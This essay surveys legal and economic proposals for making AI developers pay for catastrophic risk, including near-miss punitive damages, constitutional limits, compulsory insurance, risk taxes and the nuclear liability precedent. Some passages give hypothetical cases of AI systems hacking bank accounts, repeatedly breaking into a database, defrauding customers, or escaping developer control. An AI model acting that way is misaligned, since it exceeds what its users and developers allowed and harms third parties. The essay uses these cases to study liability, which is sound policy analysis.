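Under current American law, the participants in the clinical trial would probably get no punitive damages, because courts require malice or recklessness and a company that honestly believed its system was safe showed neither. Weil describes recklessness as something like gross negligence, and he thinks victims of AI accidents will often struggle to prove even ordinary negligence while nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. He would therefore allow near-miss damages without malice or recklessness, including in cases of strict liability.

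Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, wants the government to charge developers for catastrophic risk in advance. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he objects that near-miss damages would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and would require a major shift across all of tort law. Weil agrees that the change is big and that it would be strange to make it only for AI. He replies that it fits the main purpose of punitive damages, which he takes to be deterring conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. Compensation can deter too little whatever the defendant was thinking.

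Courts did not adopt Polinsky and Shavell's formula, which rests on reasoning similar to Weil's, and he takes this as a warning that they may not adopt his proposal either. Many judges and lawyers see punitive damages as a way to condemn bad behaviour and are reluctant to condemn a company that took reasonable care. Weil points out that criminal law punishes attempted murder more severely than an assault that causes the same injury. But attempted murder requires an intention to kill, so the comparison also gives some support to the rule he wants to abolish.

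Some developers would be reckless even under the present rule. If a company's own tests showed a 0.2% risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe and it went ahead anyway, a jury might well find that it had disregarded the danger. But companies may respond by not running the tests. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and near-miss damages would strengthen that effect, since one alarming test result could cost a company $2 billion in court. Weil's definition of N includes risks the company should have known about as well as those it knew about. This reduces the advantage of ignorance, but plaintiffs will still find the risk harder to prove without the tests.

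A state legislature could abolish the requirement of malice or recklessness, and it could do so before the first accident, whereas judges have to wait for a case. Yet when legislatures change tort law, they almost always limit liability, and Weil has found many state legislators afraid to oppose the technology industry. He hopes his proposal will look moderate if politicians ever seriously consider banning or pausing advanced AI.

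### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

A statute would still have to satisfy the US Constitution's Due Process Clause, which forbids "grossly excessive" punitive damages. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a crash that killed one person and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled the claims for $50,000, his policy limit. It went to trial instead, lost, and at first refused to pay the part of the $185,849 judgment above that limit. Campbell and his wife sued State Farm, and the Utah courts eventually awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

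The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award. It declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. When the compensation is already substantial, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount. A higher ratio may be acceptable when an especially outrageous act does little economic damage.

Weil's award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. If the limit were nine times the compensation, the company would pay $90 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. In the running example, the same limit would cap near-miss damages at $90 billion and reduce the developer's expected payment from $9.9 billion to $900 million. The $400 billion award that would have dealt with the bankrupting harm would be unconstitutional.

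*State Farm* is also a problem for the reasoning behind near-miss damages. The Utah Supreme Court had relied partly on testimony that State Farm would be punished for such conduct in at most one of every 50,000 cases. An economist would see this as a good reason to multiply the damages. The US Supreme Court replied that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells suffered.

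The best precedent for Weil is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an energy company, had agreed to pay Alliance royalties for oil and gas rights. It then made a bogus claim to own the rights, hoping to renegotiate the royalties. Alliance spent $19,000 defending its title in court. A jury awarded Alliance that sum plus 526 times as much, $10 million, in punitive damages. The Supreme Court let the award stand.

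Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for three justices, reasoned that Alliance could have lost millions of dollars if TXO's plan had worked. He quoted an example from the West Virginia Supreme Court in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could award thousands of dollars to discourage him from doing it again. The West Virginia judges had identified a category of "really stupid defendants" who did little harm but could have done a great deal. An AI developer that narrowly avoids a catastrophe looks a lot like the man with the gun, at least if it was reckless.

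The Court narrowed this reasoning in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). The widow of an Oregon smoker had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in the state. Five justices held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. They added that a court may consider potential harm only if the plaintiff might have suffered it. A jury can still treat danger to the public as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was, but it cannot award damages directly for that danger.

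Nearly all the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who were not suing, but a court might still count the danger to the plaintiffs. Suppose the catastrophe in Weil's example would have killed all 100 participants. At $10 million a life, their potential loss is $1 billion, and punitive damages of $2 billion are only twice that. But if the court multiplies the loss by its 0.2% probability, it gets $2 million, and the award is excessive again at 1,000 times that amount.

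In *TXO*, Stevens did not discount the potential loss in this way, but the company had intended the harm and its plan might well have succeeded. Judges will probably find it harder to count the full loss from a catastrophe that had a one in a million chance of happening. This is a serious difficulty for Weil, because the precedent is weakest for the risks that are small enough for a company to pay for.

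*State Farm at Three*, a law-journal article written before the Philip Morris decision, reports that several lower courts relied on "dubious notions" of potential harm to bring large awards within the single-digit limit. The Supreme Court's reasons for excluding harm to strangers apply only partly to extinction. The Court was concerned that other victims might later sue and make the company pay twice, which could not happen after an extinction. But it also worried that jurors would have to speculate about how many strangers were hurt and how badly, and they would have to speculate even more about a catastrophe that never happened.

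Weil thinks legislation might overcome some of the constitutional problem, because the Court wants companies to have fair notice of the penalties they face and a statute would provide it. Judges also compare punitive damages with the civil penalties legislators have authorised for similar conduct. In *State Farm* the relevant fine was only $10,000. A much larger statutory penalty for endangering the public might make a large award easier to defend. But an award can still be excessive when a company had fair notice, so even a carefully written statute might not permit a ratio of 200 to one. Courts outside the United States do not have to follow these decisions, though they have their own limits on punitive damages.

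### Asking juries about disasters that didn't happen

Even if the legal obstacles were removed, someone would have to estimate N. Weil proposes that experts use tests of the AI system to examine particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the probability that the system could take it and the probability that it would if it could. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the system could carry out a trillion-dollar attack and a 5% chance that it would if it could. The product is 0.2%, the same as the risk in the clinical trial. The experts would then add up the expected harm from all the routes they examined. Weil regards the total as a lower bound, since there may be routes nobody has thought of.

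Both sides would call experts, and the jury would choose an estimate that a reasonable person could have reached when the company decided to use the system. Weil argues that jurors would be better placed than a regulator judging the system in advance, because they would know how it had failed. But N is the risk as it appeared beforehand. Weil writes in his paper that experts may use the accident to decide which routes to examine, but should not raise their probabilities because it happened. He was a little more flexible on AXRP, where he said that the failure may reveal what the company knew or should have known. Jurors would still have an advantage, but a smaller one than it first seems, and after hearing about a deceitful machine they may find it hard to put themselves in the company's position before the accident.

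Trout expects courts to produce improvised estimates that vary widely and leave out much of the available information. Weil is less worried about the variation, because errors in both directions should cancel out as long as juries are not biased.

Juries' errors don't cancel out when the largest awards exceed what the company can pay. Suppose the right award against the $1 trillion developer is $500 billion, but nine juries in ten would award $50 billion and the tenth would award $4.55 trillion. The average award is correct, but the developer has only $990 billion left to pay the tenth, so its average payment is $144 billion. Experts disagree about the risk of extinction by factors of a thousand or more, so the effect could be large. A constitutional limit on the ratio would cut the average further.

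Legislators could reduce the variation by writing a formula into law. Weil would welcome one if juries could easily estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to write it yet. Legislators would also have to let courts count the value of a life to the person who lost it, which damages for a death usually leave out. Under that rule, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because there would be no suffering and no bereaved relatives to compensate. Since near-miss damages are meant to bring forward the damages that a catastrophe would have produced, a very literal court could award nothing for the risk of extinction. Weil doubts that any court would do this after accepting the rest of his argument.

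His broader reply is that every policy for reducing the risk, including regulation, depends on some estimate of its size. This is true, but a regulator can often manage with a much rougher estimate. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, a security measure that costs $200 million and halves the risk of extinction is worth requiring whenever that risk is above one in 200 million. A regulator who is confident of that doesn't need to know whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million. A jury setting near-miss damages does need to know, because the award would be a thousand times larger at the higher risk. But the regulator has to know that the measure works, and Weil prefers liability mainly because regulators usually don't know this.

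### Better lawyers instead of safer systems

Trout also doubts that near-miss damages would make companies safer. He thinks that harms correlated with catastrophic risks may be hard to find, and that punishing companies for them gives an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix. Companies might decide that a strong legal team is a safer investment than safety research.

Lawyers have a clear financial advantage over safety research because a company can hire them after the accident. Suppose the clinical-trial incident has a 10% chance of happening and the correct award is $20 billion. For $50 million, a legal team could persuade the jury that the risk of catastrophe was 0.1% instead of 0.2%, saving the company $10 billion. The company would pay the team only if the case reached court, so the expected cost would be $5 million. Safety research that actually halved the risk might save just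 as much, but the company would have to pay for it whether or not the incident happened, and the jury might not believe that it had worked.

Any defendant can hire good lawyers, but they are a bigger problem here because N is so uncertain. Lawyers in an ordinary case argue about injuries that doctors can examine, while those in a near-miss case argue about the probability of something that has never happened, so they have more room to change the jury's mind.

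Lawyers would weaken the incentive without removing it. A company that expected its lawyers to halve the award would still expect to pay $1 billion in punitive damages for the clinical-trial system, compared with $1 million in compensation, so it would have good reason to pay for any precaution that reliably saved more than it cost. Trout would avoid the courtroom argument by having experts estimate the risk and charging developers a fee before they train a system. Weil objects that nobody can yet measure how dangerous a system is before its release, whereas an accident provides at least some evidence.

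## The reply that ordinary lawsuits already discourage steps towards catastrophe

Near-miss damages would require new legislation and perhaps a change of mind at the Supreme Court, but a more modest reply to the skeptics requires neither. Many safety measures are shared precautions, which lower the chance of both smaller harms and catastrophe. For example, a company that protects its AI models against theft keeps them away from both fraudsters and terrorists. If it does so because it fears lawsuits from fraud victims, it also makes everyone a little safer from terrorists.

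Testing a system before release or delaying the release can work in the same way. Weil expects the threat of liability to push developers mostly towards measures that reduce risk while keeping most of the benefit, which he thinks will sometimes mean going more slowly.

### What a shared precaution is worth to the company

A company has a financial reason to take a shared precaution if the cost, c, is less than everything the company expects to save:

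c < ah + by + ey

Here h is the payable harm, y is the company's assets, and a, b and e are the amounts by which the precaution lowers the probabilities of payable harm, bankrupting harm and extinction. The first two terms come from liability law, and the last is the company's own stake in survival, which does not depend on the law.

Suppose a measure would halve all three risks in the running example.

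| Risk halved | Gain to society | Gain to the developer without liability law | Gain to the developer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payable harm | $50 million | nothing | $50 million |
| Bankrupting harm | $2.5 billion | nothing | $500 million |
| Extinction | $40 trillion | $500 million | $500 million |
| All three | about $40 trillion | $500 million | $1.05 billion |

If the measure costs $800 million, the developer buys it only if liability law applies. Buying it cuts the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%, even though nobody could sue over extinction. If the measure costs $2 billion, the developer refuses it either way, and society loses about $40 trillion in expected benefit.

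Most of the extra incentive comes from the harm that would bankrupt the developer. If the system might either do $10 billion of damage or kill everyone, with nothing in between, the developer would pay at most $550 million for the measure, barely more than it would pay without the law. The incentive would be stronger if small accidents were frequent. If the $10 billion accident had a 10% chance of happening instead of 1%, halving that chance would be worth $500 million by itself.

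The same calculation applies to delay. Suppose that waiting for better tests would halve all three risks, and that each month of waiting costs the developer $300 million in profit. The developer would wait about seven weeks without liability law and three and a half months with it.

These figures assume strict liability. Negligence could do better or worse, depending on whether judges and juries think a careful developer would take the measure. If they did, a developer that took it would owe nothing after either of the disasters that leave courts standing. It would save the whole $1.1 billion of expected liability instead of half, so it would pay up to $1.6 billion for the measure. It would still refuse to pay $2 billion, although a court could easily call that refusal careless, since halving the payable and bankrupting risks alone is worth $2.55 billion to society. If courts did not expect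 developers to take the measure, skipping it would cost the developer nothing in court, and the most it would pay would fall back to $500 million.

### Which steps a victim can sue over today

A lawsuit can discourage a step towards catastrophe only if the step injures somebody who can sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases in which they think a developer would plausibly be liable under existing law. Each involves a mistake that could matter far more with a more capable system.

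The first is careless development, as in their example of the escaped computer worm. Better containment would have stopped the worm, and it might also stop a dangerous AI system from escaping.

The second is autonomous misbehaviour. Some months after a model's release, a user tells it to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. People who fear that humans will lose control of AI worry about much the same behaviour on a larger scale.

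The third is misuse. A company releases a system without testing carefully for dangerous uses or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Careful testing and reasonable safeguards might also have stopped somebody from using the system to make a biological weapon.

None of these cases is certain to succeed. A manufacturer is generally not liable for a criminal's misuse of its product if it could not have foreseen that misuse. AI companies would find that defence awkward, because many have publicly warned about misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. State courts disagree about guns, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect they may disagree about AI too.

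The bank-account case is also weak because, as Ramakrishnan points out, negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. He also describes a model that repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging anything. The company has to spend heavily to work out what happened, and tort law offers no remedy. These gaps matter for catastrophic risk because fraud and break-ins are among the clearest signs that a system is out of its developer's control.

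Ramakrishnan wants judges to close the gaps by recognising a duty to take care not to release systems that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from such behaviour alone. This would help victims who cannot find an expert witness, since many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access.

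### What lawsuits add besides money

To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to find out what the company knew and which precautions it considered. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that people who sued carmakers helped bring about recalls through their own investigations. In one of the first suits over a chatbot, a family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, while OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Under strict liability, plaintiffs could win without such evidence, so they would have less reason to look for it. They would still have some reason, since proof of bad conduct can bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

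Embarrassing evidence can also drive away customers and investors. Suppose the developer in the running example would lose $20 billion of business after the $10 billion accident, on top of the damages. Halving the chance of the accident would then reduce its expected losses by $150 million instead of $50 million, and under strict liability the most it would pay for the shared precaution would rise to $1.15 billion. Bad publicity adds nothing to the developer's losses from the bankrupting harm, which already takes everything it has. The developer would spend $2 billion on the precaution only if damages and lost business from the $10 billion accident came to more than $200 billion, a fifth of its value. That is a large loss, though perhaps not impossible for a company whose value depends on public trust.

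Lawsuits can also spread good practice to companies that have never been sued. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so once most developers adopt a precaution, the others take a legal risk by skipping it. On AXRP, Weil said that even voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, could have a similar effect.

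But this process rewards developers for catching up with good practice more than for improving on it. Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard training and testing before releasing a model, but somebody gets round the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. That is a serious limitation if the usual precautions would not prevent a catastrophe. Judges are also slow to set higher standards, because most claims settle before a court can rule on them.

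Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that lawsuits will produce much openness or much safety. Their evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks. After an attack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes prefer that nobody record which safeguards were in place, in case a plaintiff obtains the record. Insurers also struggle to measure a customer's security, so they mostly base premiums on revenue or industry, and a customer that improves its security saves little. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI companies and their insurers to respond to liability similarly, with more lawyers and symbolic safeguards.

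The comparison is most worrying for companies whose insurance covers nearly everything they could owe. If the developer in the running example were insured against the $10 billion accident, at a premium that ignored its precautions, it would lose the $50 million incentive in the first row of the table. It would still pay up to $1 billion for the measure, because the bankrupting harm is far larger than any policy would cover. The concern about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because a developer facing ruin has even more reason than an ordinary company to keep damaging facts out of its files.

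Ramakrishnan gives an example in which the fear of lawsuits makes a developer choose the more dangerous option. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and log what customers do with it, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run it. Published weights are easier to misuse. But if a criminal uses them in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was involved, so the developer has less to fear in court. This incentive exists under both liability rules, though under negligence the developer must also consider that a jury might find it careless to publish the weights.

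### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Much of the debate among supporters of liability is about whether to replace negligence with a stricter rule. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, provided judges extend it as he suggests.

One of his reasons is that negligence covers more of the steps towards a catastrophe than product liability does. Product liability generally applies when a company sells or distributes something, so it would often not cover a company that uses a dangerous model internally, lets a thief steal the weights or publishes them for free. Negligence applies to all of these, because the duty to take reasonable care does not depend on a sale.

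He also argues that strict liability would discourage useful features, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model did but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a user asks for code that a criminal could misuse but that the user almost certainly wants for an honest purpose. A developer that had to pay for every misuse would have a strong reason to make the model refuse. Under negligence, it would pay only if providing the code was unreasonable. Weil would rather charge developers for all the harm and subsidise the benefits of AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the code, and that the government is unlikely to manage one precise enough to do so. His argument has some force even for catastrophic risks, because a model that helps attackers find flaws in software can also help defenders fix them.

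The sharpest disagreement is about the decision to release a system at all. Not releasing it is the precaution most fully shared among the three risks, since it removes all of them from that release. Weil writes in his 2024 post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law does not treat withholding a system as a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. He compares the decision to driving. After a crash, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

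Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about AI. He argues that social norms allow people to drive for pleasure but do not allow a company to release a dangerous system on the grounds that nobody could predict what it would do. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He quotes Lord Reid, a British judge, who wrote in a 1951 case that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. But the cricket club won that case because the chance of a ball hitting a passer-by was so small. A developer could make the same argument about a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, although the possible harm is far greater.

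Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case he examined, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. This suggests that the companies' lawyers don't expect Weil's reading of the law to protect them, but it is weak evidence about how judges would treat a developer that had followed every accepted practice.

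### A supplement to regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that ordinary lawsuits encourage precautions, but still call tort law a complement to regulation. The two can strengthen each other. Breaking a safety rule is powerful evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks one risks paying damages as well as a fine. That added risk is most useful when inspectors would struggle to notice the violation. Obeying the rule usually does not guarantee that a company will win in court, so it has a reason to do more than the rule requires.

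This arithmetic is why skeptics don't accept liability as a substitute. Strict liability could make a real difference if many good precautions cost between $500 million and $1.05 billion, but the developer would still refuse any that cost more, however much society stood to gain. Liability also adds an incentive only for preventing the smaller harms, and precautions against those may do little to prevent the worst ones.

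A large lawsuit can make a developer less careful while it waits for the verdict. Suppose the developer has already caused the $5 trillion disaster and has a 90% chance of losing in court and going bankrupt. Its owners can expect to keep only a tenth of its $1 trillion, so a further disaster would cost them a tenth as much. They would pay $105 million for the shared precaution instead of $1.05 billion, and their stake in preventing extinction would fall from $500 million to $50 million. Ramakrishnan warns that such a company might race to build a more powerful system in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment. Partly for this reason, he wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anybody is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking that they do.

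## The alternative of payments, rules and court orders before any harm

Nobody can punish a company after an extinction, but a government can act beforehand by charging the company for the risk it creates, restricting it with rules or stopping it with a court order. A charge is closest to liability because the company can still choose to take the risk if it pays, whereas rules and court orders leave it less choice. All three require someone to judge the danger before it materialises, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can do that well enough.

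### Why compulsory insurance is not enough

The simplest way to make a company pay in advance is to require it to buy insurance. Weil suggests that legislators require more cover as a system's dangerous capabilities grow. A developer that could not get a policy from an insurer, or the equivalent money from investors, could not release the system. Weil expects an insurer to be more cautious than a developer that believes in its own product. The developer would also start paying for the risk when it released the system, rather than years later in court.

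But insurers charge for claims they may have to pay. Suppose the law requires the developer in the running example to carry $200 billion of cover. The insurer expects to pay $100 million for the payable harm and $200 million for the bankrupting harm (0.1% of the $200 billion limit), so a fair premium is $300 million. The risk of extinction adds nothing to the premium, so halving that risk alone would not lower it. A measure that halved the risk of the payable harm but doubled the risk of extinction would lower the premium by $50 million.

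Near-miss damages would partly fix this, because an insurer that had to pay them would need to estimate the risk of extinction before setting a price. However, some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that too. The policy limit would also cap what the insurer could lose.

Insurers may not be willing to sell enough cover even for disasters that people survive. When Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed for its first public sale of shares in October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than such an incident could cause.

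### A tax on losses the company could not pay

After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) proposed in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* to combine strict liability with a tax, so that companies would be charged for disasters that they and their insurers could not pay for. The company in charge of a dangerous activity would be liable for all the damage, with no legal cap. When they wrote, American law capped an oil company's liability for a spill at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or reckless. The company would also have to show in advance that it had enough assets or insurance to pay for most accidents. They suggest starting from the worst loss the industry has experienced so far, which for deep-water drilling meant the $20 billion fund that BP set up.

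The company would then pay a tax equal to the expected value of the losses it could not cover. The running example would require the following tax.

| Outcome | Expected loss to society | Expected liability | Tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payable harm | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| Bankrupting harm | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Extinction | $80 trillion | nothing | $80 trillion |

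Viscusi and Zeckhauser would tax only the part of a loss that exceeds the company's resources, because they assume a court will collect the rest. For a catastrophe that would leave no court to do so, the tax has to cover the whole loss.

A tax of $80 trillion is 80 times what the developer is worth, so in practice it would stop the release. This is the main advantage of charging in advance. Under liability, a developer that couldn't afford the damages for a near miss might still go ahead and hope that none happens. For smaller risks, the tax also rewards precautions that liability doesn't. If the risk of extinction is one in a million, the tax is $80 billion, and halving the risk saves the developer $40 billion even if the chance of smaller accidents stays the same.

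Setting the tax is the hard part. Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that officials could estimate the risk well, so they suggest an auction in which other companies or insurers bid to take on a small share of the excess losses. For the bankrupting harm, the excess is $4 trillion. A bidder that took on 0.25% of it would have to pay $10 billion if the disaster happened, which is about as much as Weil thinks a large policy can cover. If the disaster has a 0.1% probability, the bidder's expected payment is $10 million, and it would ask for at least that much. The government would multiply the lowest bid by 400 to get the full charge, which would be $4 billion if that bid were $10 million.

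The same auction would price extinction at zero, because bidders would never have to pay their share of the loss and would keep undercutting each other. Viscusi and Zeckhauser recognise a similar limit in discussing a "doomsday rock", an asteroid large enough to kill most or all of humanity. They conclude that insurance against it would be woefully inadequate and probably irrelevant. Their scheme can therefore use market prices to deal with bankrupting harm, but for extinction somebody has to estimate the risk without help from anyone who would lose money if the estimate were wrong.

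Weil doubts that an AI risk tax would work. He argues that a tax suits climate change because officials can measure a company's emissions and estimate the harm from each ton, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he thinks, it is hard to measure how much a developer's decision adds to the danger, but people can often trace harm to the developer once it happens. This is a good argument for using liability against harms that developers could pay for, but it doesn't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to trace the cause.

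Underestimating the risk could also make the tax useless. Suppose the true risk of extinction from a release is one in 100,000, but officials base the tax on one in 10 million. The developer pays $8 billion for a risk that costs everyone else $800 billion, and if it expects $50 billion in profit, it goes ahead. Overestimating the risk could block a system that would have done far more good than harm.

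### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout, who objects to near-miss damages, has a detailed plan for estimating the risk. The government would act as insurer of last resort, and every developer training a model above a certain size would have to buy its cover. The fee for each training run would depend partly on the computing power used. Officials would decide how bad various disasters would be, but would take the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own staff.

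Developers would understate the risk to reduce their fees. Rewarding forecasters for being right would normally discourage this, but nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004 and that doesn't require anyone to observe the outcome. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

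Suppose experts are asked whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a given disaster. They predict that 15% of them will say yes, but 30% do. Prelec's scoring gives each yes the logarithm of 30/15, or about 0.69, and each no the logarithm of 70/85, or about −0.19. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Each expert can therefore expect an honest answer to be more common than predicted, and so to score highest, as long as most of the others are also honest.

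Developers would still have a conflict of interest. Trout would either make the rewards for honesty very large or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. In the second case, a developer would gain by reporting the risks of its rivals' systems, since that would raise their fees. Developers might agree to protect one another, so he would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

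The survey can make experts report their estimates honestly, but those estimates may still be wrong. If nearly everyone in the field underestimates a danger, their honest answers will be too low. This is a serious weakness when experts disagree as much as they do about extinction, though juries and regulators would have to rely on many of the same people.

The fees also have to fall when a developer takes precautions. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government cover because officials calculated them from a plant's maximum power output. An operator could pay less by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. A fee that depended only on computing power would have the same fault. Trout wants developers to learn from the fees which risks to reduce, so the survey would have to include each developer's safety measures as well as the size of its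 model.

He would spend the revenue on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. The government would add up the square roots of the private contributions to a project, square the sum, and pay the difference between that figure and the amount contributed. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The aim is to support research that helps the whole industry but that no single company has enough reason to pay for.

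Trout notes that governments would be as unable to pay after an existential catastrophe as companies. The government's "insurance" would therefore never pay a claim for extinction, and the fee is really a tax. The fee still gives the developer the same incentive, because it is due before training begins. Since the government would never pay a claim, it needs no reserve for this risk and can spend the money on research immediately.

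### The nuclear precedent

For catastrophes that insurers could still cover, Trout would copy more of the American system for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor buys private insurance, which now covers $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing above that amount.

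Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends strict liability for AI developers after any event that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable, the law would cap the amount, and insurance would be compulsory. He argues that a cap need not weaken incentives if it is well above what the developer could pay on its own. He thinks that without a cap, insurers would charge so much that few developers could afford cover. He doubts that raising a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

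That figure looks low for a large developer. The developer in the running example is worth $1 trillion, so a $200 billion cap would cut its expected liability for the bankrupting harm from $1 billion to $200 million. To meet Trout's own condition, the cap would have to be well above $1 trillion, and insurers probably could not cover that. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would abolish caps. They called the $375 million of private insurance then required of nuclear operators "ridiculously low" compared with the possible losses.

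Trout's best evidence is what nuclear insurers do besides paying claims. Their specialist engineers inspect plants regularly, and they model the causes of accidents because there have been too few accidents to rely on statistics. The operators have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which one of their insurers requires its members to join. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

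Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to copy the superficial practices of insurers against cyberattacks. Cyber insurers compete for customers, who can leave if an insurer demands too much, and whatever one insurer learns about safety soon helps its rivals. Trout expects AI insurers to have less competition because they would pool their money to cover such large risks, as nuclear insurers do, and customers would have to stay because the insurance would be compulsory. This answers the objection only in part, because nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, and AI inspectors may have no comparable knowledge.

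Weil makes a similar point when he rejects the nuclear model. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, and he notes that nuclear power has caused far less harm than coal or gas. But he argues that no rules short of a worldwide ban on building models beyond a certain level of capability would guarantee the safety of an arbitrarily capable AI system. He therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the very worst outcomes, which a cap on liability passes to the public. He thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters. He adds that strict regulation almost entirely stifled the growth of nuclear power in the United States.

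Weil's objection is strongest for harm that would bankrupt the developer, because a liability cap then removes money that a court could have collected. A cap makes no difference for extinction, since the developer would pay nothing with or without one. Nuclear insurers, like other insurers, have no financial reason to consider harm they would never pay for, although their inspectors might still find faults that could lead to it.

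### When rules work better than lawsuits

Two of Shavell's four considerations favour regulation over liability, and both are as strong as possible for extinction, because the harm would exceed any company's assets and the company would certainly escape suit. The other two are who knows more about the risk and what each system costs to run, and these usually favour liability. Saving the cost of a regulator is a poor reason to accept an unregulated risk of extinction, so the serious argument for liability is that companies may know more about the risk than a regulator would.

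Shavell usually recommends using both liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that a regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need if it worked alone. Suppose the containment wall is worth building at some of the chemical plants but not at others, and the inspectors can't tell which, so they require only the valve. Owners of the more dangerous plants then build the wall voluntarily, because they expect to pay for leaks.

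This division of labour fails for extinction. If a developer knows its system is unusually dangerous, the threat of damages for extinction will not make it do more than the rules require. Regulators therefore can't set a modest minimum and rely on lawsuits for the rest, except to the extent that precautions against smaller accidents also reduce the risk of extinction. They have to set the right standard themselves or charge for the remaining risk, and both require knowledge that Shavell says regulators often lack.

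Wiener argues for acting early because nobody could learn from a catastrophe of this kind afterwards. He thinks uncertainty about a danger is a weak reason for precaution on its own, though people often give it. Regulators are uncertain about many new products, and it can make sense to allow them, watch what happens and change the rules after the first accidents. Aviation became safer largely in this way. This works only if somebody survives the accident to correct the mistake. Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. For example, a rule that slowed down only the most careful AI developers might make things worse.

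Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best form of liability for AI, but he reaches a similar conclusion through a legal argument. Everybody depends on developers to discover new dangers, so he considers it perverse to rely on a system that discourages them from looking. He doesn't think judges or legislators could fix this by changing the liability rules, and he calls regulation before harm "urgently required". The independent checks he proposes would also give regulators some of the knowledge they lack, because officials could demand tests and read the results.

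### What California and New York require

Two American states have passed laws of this kind, though both mostly require transparency. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

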